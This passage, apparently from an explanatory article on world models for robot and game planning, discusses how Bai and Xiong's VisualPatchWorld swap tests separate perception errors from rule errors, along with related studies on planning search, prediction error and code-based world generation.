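Correcting the state alone adds 10 percentage points, correcting the rules alone adds 40, and correcting both adds 60. The combined gain is larger than the sum of the separate gains because a correct reading of the door doesn't help when the rules are wrong. A researcher who corrected only the state would attribute a loss of 10 points to perception errors, although correcting the state adds 20 points once the rules are right.

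### Choosing a form and fitting its constants

Bai and Xiong (2026), in *VisualPatchWorld*, applied both swaps to a system that learns its transition rules as a program. They used the four tasks on which Maes and colleagues tested LeWorldModel. Push-T involves pushing a block, and TwoRoom involves passing through a door. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must bring its fingertip to a target, and in Cube, a gripper must move a cube to a target.

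The system first chooses a general form for the rules from a short list that a person wrote for each task. For Push-T, the list comes from three questions:

- Does the agent build up speed, or respond at once to each command?
- Does the block keep sliding after a push, or stop?
- Does the block move only on contact, or whenever the agent acts?

Three questions with two possible answers each give 2³ = 8 possible forms. To choose among them, the system resets the simulator, runs short experiments and compares the results with each form's predictions. For example, it can push the block and then stop pushing. If the block stops moving too, the four forms in which it keeps sliding fail this test. The system chooses the form with the most correct predictions.

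The system then fits the constants in that form, such as the stiffness of the contact, to recorded trajectories. It minimises the error over a whole rollout:

loss = Σₜ ‖predicted stateₜ − true stateₜ‖²

Small errors in the same direction add up from step to step. If the predicted speed is too low by 1 pixel per step, the position is 8 pixels off after eight steps, and the squared error has grown from 1 to 64. The system repeats the fit from several starting values and keeps the constants with the lowest error on recordings it did not use for fitting.

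### What each swap restored

To plan, the system generates candidate sequences of actions, predicts where each one leads and prefers those that end near the goal. Bai and Xiong varied the source of the state and the method of scoring candidates. In an intermediate condition, the learned rules score every candidate and the simulator re-checks the most promising ones, usually the top 30%. Each single-task result comes from 50 attempts.

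| State | Scoring of plans | TwoRoom | Reacher | Push-T | Cube | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From images | Learned rules | 96% | 60% | 22% | 66% | 61.0% |
| Oracle | Learned rules | 96% | 72% | 22% | 86% | 69.0% |
| From images | Learned rules, best plans re-checked | 100% | 70% | 88% | 78% | 84.0% |
| Oracle | Learned rules, best plans re-checked | 100% | 100% | 96% | 84% | 95.0% |
| Oracle | True simulator | 100% | 100% | 96% | 94% | 97.5% |

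On Push-T, using the oracle state made no difference, but replacing the learned rules with the true simulator raised success from 22% to 96%, so the failures came from the rules. On Cube, the oracle state raised success from 66% to 86%, most of the way to the simulator's 94%, so perception errors mattered more. The size of that gain is uncertain, because success on Cube with the oracle state and learned rules averaged 79.6% over five runs, which would make the gain about 14 points rather than 20.

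Push-T also had a perception problem, which the bad rules hid. When the simulator re-checked the best plans, using the oracle state instead of images raised success from 88% to 96%. These figures suggest that relying on images spoils about one good plan in twelve. That would lower a 22% success rate only to about 20%, a difference of one attempt in 50.

On Reacher, both components needed repair. Averaged over five runs, success was 61.2% with neither change, 76.0% with the oracle state, 74.4% with re-checked plans and 100% with both. If the two faults were independent, as in the door example, we would expect a success rate of 0.760 × 0.744 = 57% when both are present, close to the measured 61.2%.

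No condition combines state from images with a full search in the simulator, so the re-checked plans have to substitute for it. They do so imperfectly, because the simulator never checks good plans that the learned rules rank too low.

### How accurate were the extracted positions?

The extractor for Push-T is hand-built. It separates the objects by colour, takes the centre of each coloured region as the object's position and works out the angle from the region's shape. In a test on 99 frames, it found every object, with a typical position error of 1.8 pixels.

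Bai and Xiong also tried a general vision-language model, Qwen3.5-397B. It usually named the objects and their relations correctly, but its typical position error was 236 pixels. In one frame, it correctly placed the block to the right of the agent but got the vertical positions of both wrong by more than 150 pixels. A planner could not use such a description to aim a push, even though it would look sensible to a reader.

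The comparison is not quite even, because the hand-built extractor had a fixed correction that converts image positions into the simulator's coordinates and the vision-language model did not. Part of the 236 pixels may therefore come from a wrong scale or origin, which a similar correction could remove.

Whether an error is small also depends on the task. On Cube, the typical error was 0.08 in normalised units. In one example, the cube was 0.003 from its goal, but the extractor put the distance at 0.092, which changed the symbol "block near goal" from true to false. On Reacher, the fingertip must end within 0.05 of the target. The extractor's typical errors were 0.115 for the fingertip and 0.130 for the target. The extractor also failed to recover the joint angles, which the learned rules for the arm depend on.

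### A rule of the wrong form

Bai and Xiong compared VisualPatchWorld with versions of six earlier systems that write world models as code, including WorldCoder and PoE-World. On Reacher, the versions of WorldCoder and another system, PatchWorld, moved the fingertip as if it were a free point. VisualPatchWorld's rules turn the joints and then calculate where the fingertip ends up. In simplified code, the two rules are:

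```python
# Free point: the action shifts the fingertip
finger = finger + action

# Jointed arm: the action turns the joints
angles = angles + B @ [1, dx, dy]
finger = forward_kinematics(angles)
```

Here dx and dy are the two parts of the action, B is a table of fitted constants, and forward kinematics is the geometry that converts joint angles into a position.

The first rule fails because it always adds the same shift for the same action, while the correct shift depends on the arm's position. If a straight arm 20 cm long points to the right, turning the shoulder anticlockwise by 0.1 radians moves the fingertip up by about 2 cm. If the arm points straight up, the same turn moves the fingertip about 2 cm to the left. No single shift fits both positions, whereas many values fit the data when a video leaves a block's mass undetermined.

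Over 12 predicted steps, the free-point rules had an average fingertip error of 0.86, and planning succeeded in 6% to 8% of attempts. VisualPatchWorld had an error of 0.04 and succeeded in 72%. The other four systems had errors between 0.11 and 0.23 and succeeded in 18% to 30%.

The swap test does not distinguish a rule with the wrong form from one with badly fitted constants, because replacing the rules fixes both problems. Refitting the constants can help distinguish them. If the error stays large whatever values the constants take, even on the training data, the form is probably wrong.

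### Small prediction errors and bad plans

On Push-T, VisualPatchWorld's error after one step was 1.0 pixel, compared with 2.4 pixels for a simpler collision rule. After eight steps, the errors were 10.0 and 11.8 pixels, a much smaller relative difference. VisualPatchWorld's plans succeeded in only 22% of attempts.

An average over all steps can hide errors at the moments that matter. If a block moves 5 pixels in each of 10 steps and stays still for the other 90, a model that predicts no movement has an average error of only 0.5 pixels, but it is useless for planning a push. Total movement isn't a reliable guide either. In one episode with contact, the block moved a total of 140.4 pixels, but VisualPatchWorld's rules predicted only 16.2. Another system's code predicted 27.8, which is closer, but that system's plans succeeded in only 2% of attempts.

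A planner has to choose the best plan, and a model with a lower prediction error can lead it to choose a worse one. Suppose the goal is at 20 cm and three plans would move a block to 10, 12 and 14 cm. Model A predicts 13, 15 and 17 cm, so its mean squared error is 9, but it ranks the plans correctly. Model B predicts 13, 12 and 11 cm, which gives a lower error of 6 but ranks the worst plan first.

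In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) split the error of neural world models into two parts. The first is the error in the average outcome of all the candidate plans, which is model A's only error. The second is the error in how each plan's outcome differs from that average, which is model B's only error. They tested four types of model on the same four tasks and used the true outcomes to correct one part at a time.

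The error in the average was larger than the error in the differences in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. But in six of those 14, correcting only the differences led to better rankings and better choices of plan than correcting only the average, even though it left more error. In a separate experiment with LeWorldModel on Push-T and Reacher, correcting the average worked better, so neither repair is always better. Min and colleagues also trained models with several new objectives, some of which reduced errors in the differences, but they could not confirm any improvement in actual planning.

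### Did the model know about the walls?

A model can also plan well with rules that are plainly wrong. In an appendix, Bai and Xiong describe the learned rules for TwoRoom as a linear formula with no term for walls, doors or collisions, so predicted paths pass through walls. Planning still succeeded in 96% of attempts.

One possible reason is that each goal was only 25 steps from the start, so some routes may never have met a wall. The planner also rechecked the true state every few steps, which limits how far a wrong prediction can take it off course. Without walls, the predicted distance to the goal also changes smoothly as the actions change, which makes the search easier. Testing whether the model represents walls would require starts and goals on opposite sides of one.

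However, a figure in the same paper describes the TwoRoom program differently, with constraints for walls and doors and with motion that stops at the edge of the room. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of the Cube program. A table lists a rule in which the cube moves only when the gripper holds it, while the figure describes a linear formula. We therefore can't tell from the high TwoRoom score whether a model without walls is good enough. Because the models are programs, anyone with the code can check which descriptions are right.

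### When the search is at fault

A plan can also fail because the planner never tries a good sequence of actions. To guard against this, Bai and Xiong used planners that succeeded at least 90% of the time with the true simulator. A coarser planner on Reacher succeeded in 8% of attempts with learned rules and the oracle state, but in only 16% with the true simulator, so its failures came mostly from the planner rather than the rules.

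Gao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *IMWM*, tested LeWorldModel in a similar way. They replaced its learned predictor with the true dynamics and kept the same encoder, planner and number of candidates. Success rose only from 66.2% to 76.8% on Cube and fell slightly on TwoRoom, from 87.7% to 85.5%. In 127 of the 139 failures on Cube and 86 of the 87 on TwoRoom, none of the recorded candidates would have reached the goal. The researchers then kept the learned predictor but started the search from similar demonstrations and added a second score for promising actions. Success rose to 94.7% on Cube and 99.2% on TwoRoom.

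Gao and colleagues conclude that the search was the bottleneck, but the encoder may also be part of the problem on Cube. LeWorldModel's planner looks for plans whose predicted vector is close to the vector of a goal image. Min and colleagues tested this closeness measure by replacing each predicted vector with the encoder's vector for what actually happened. On Push-T, the correlation between the measure's ranking of plans and their true ranking rose from 0.193 to 0.631, so the predictor had lost information that the encoder preserved. On Cube, the correlation stayed near zero, and a planner guided by such a measure could easily fail to find good plans.

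In *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models*, Matoses Gimenez, Papuc and colleagues (2026) planned block rearrangements as sequences of complete skills, such as stacking one block on another. With hand-written skill labels and rules for when each skill applies, the planner succeeded in over 90% of tasks that needed up to six skills. It succeeded less often on longer tasks, which the researchers attribute to the harder search rather than the world model.

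### Diagnosing failures without a simulator

A robot in a real room has no oracle state, but it can compare its expectations with what it observes next. *Beyond One-Step Accuracy* (2026) applies this idea to LeWorldModel's failures on Cube. Before acting, the planner estimates how far from the goal its best plans will end. After acting, it makes a new estimate from a new observation. In 35 of 52 failures, the new estimate was more than five times the old one, a sign that the first was too optimistic. The jump alone does not show whether the rules were wrong or the encoder misread one of the images.

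Researchers can also inspect failures and label their causes:

- *Vis2State* (2026) covers a system that turns visual puzzles into programs. Perception was the largest source of error on three of four puzzle sets, at 44% to 55%. On the fourth, the largest was mistakes in the state or the rules, at 44%.
- *World Models in Words* (2026) covers vision-language models that describe physical events step by step. Of the invalid descriptions, 28% mainly had a wrong transition and 22% a wrong state.
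- *SIMPACT* (2025) covers robots that plan in simulations built from images. Planning failures were more common than failures of perception or execution.

Such labels show how often each fault occurs, but not how much repairing it would help. In the door example, 60 of 100 attempts fail, and in 10 of those both the encoder and the rules are wrong. Giving each of those 10 a single label would leave out one of the faults, and fixing only one would not make the attempt succeed.

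### How much do VisualPatchWorld's scores show?

With the oracle state, VisualPatchWorld averaged 69.0%, 23.5 points higher than the best earlier code-writing system. But it was given a short list of suitable forms for each task and could run experiments in the simulator to choose one, while the other systems had to write their rules from scratch. Bai and Xiong also adapted the other systems to a shared set-up, which removed WorldCoder's exploration of the live environment and PoE-World's own planner. The lead therefore shows the value of knowing the right form, but it is not a fair ranking of the original systems.

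Most of the results come from a single run, although five runs with the oracle state and learned rules gave a similar mean of 67.5%. The system learned all its rules from true simulator states, so even the condition with images tests perception only during planning. Learning the rules from extracted states would be harder, since position errors could distort the fitted constants or lead the system to choose the wrong form for a rule.

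LeWorldModel, which learns from images, averages 85.8% on the same four tasks. Its training data and planning set-up were different, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of writing rules as code. Its 96% score on Push-T does show that good planning on that task is possible without readable rules.

### Drawing the state instead of reading it

Chen, Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Code World Model*, avoid the problem of reading state from images by working in the opposite direction. Their system generates game-like worlds in which code holds the state and a video model draws it:

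1. A coding agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, writes and revises a program that stores the state and updates positions, collisions and other details.
2. A simple renderer turns the state into a rough video made of basic shapes, which shows where things are and how the camera moves.
3. A video model turns the rough video into realistic frames, guided by a text description of how everything should look.

If the program stores a door as shut, the door is shut in that world, and no encoder has to infer this from an image. The state also persists when it is out of view. In the researchers' example, a player kills a city's ruler and leaves, and the program can track the effects on trade and alliances until the player returns.

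The system is still a prototype and does not yet generate video in real time. The researchers trained the video model on about 5.6 hours of gameplay. They show examples in which it follows the rough video closely, but they do not measure how often it departs from the state. The coding agent started from existing game code for player controls and collisions.

The frames can still fail to match the state. The video model might draw an open door where the program has a shut one, or add a crate that is not in the program, so the player could walk through it. Detecting these errors automatically would again require an encoder that reads the state from the frame. A robot needs that encoder from the start, because no program supplies the state of the room its camera records.
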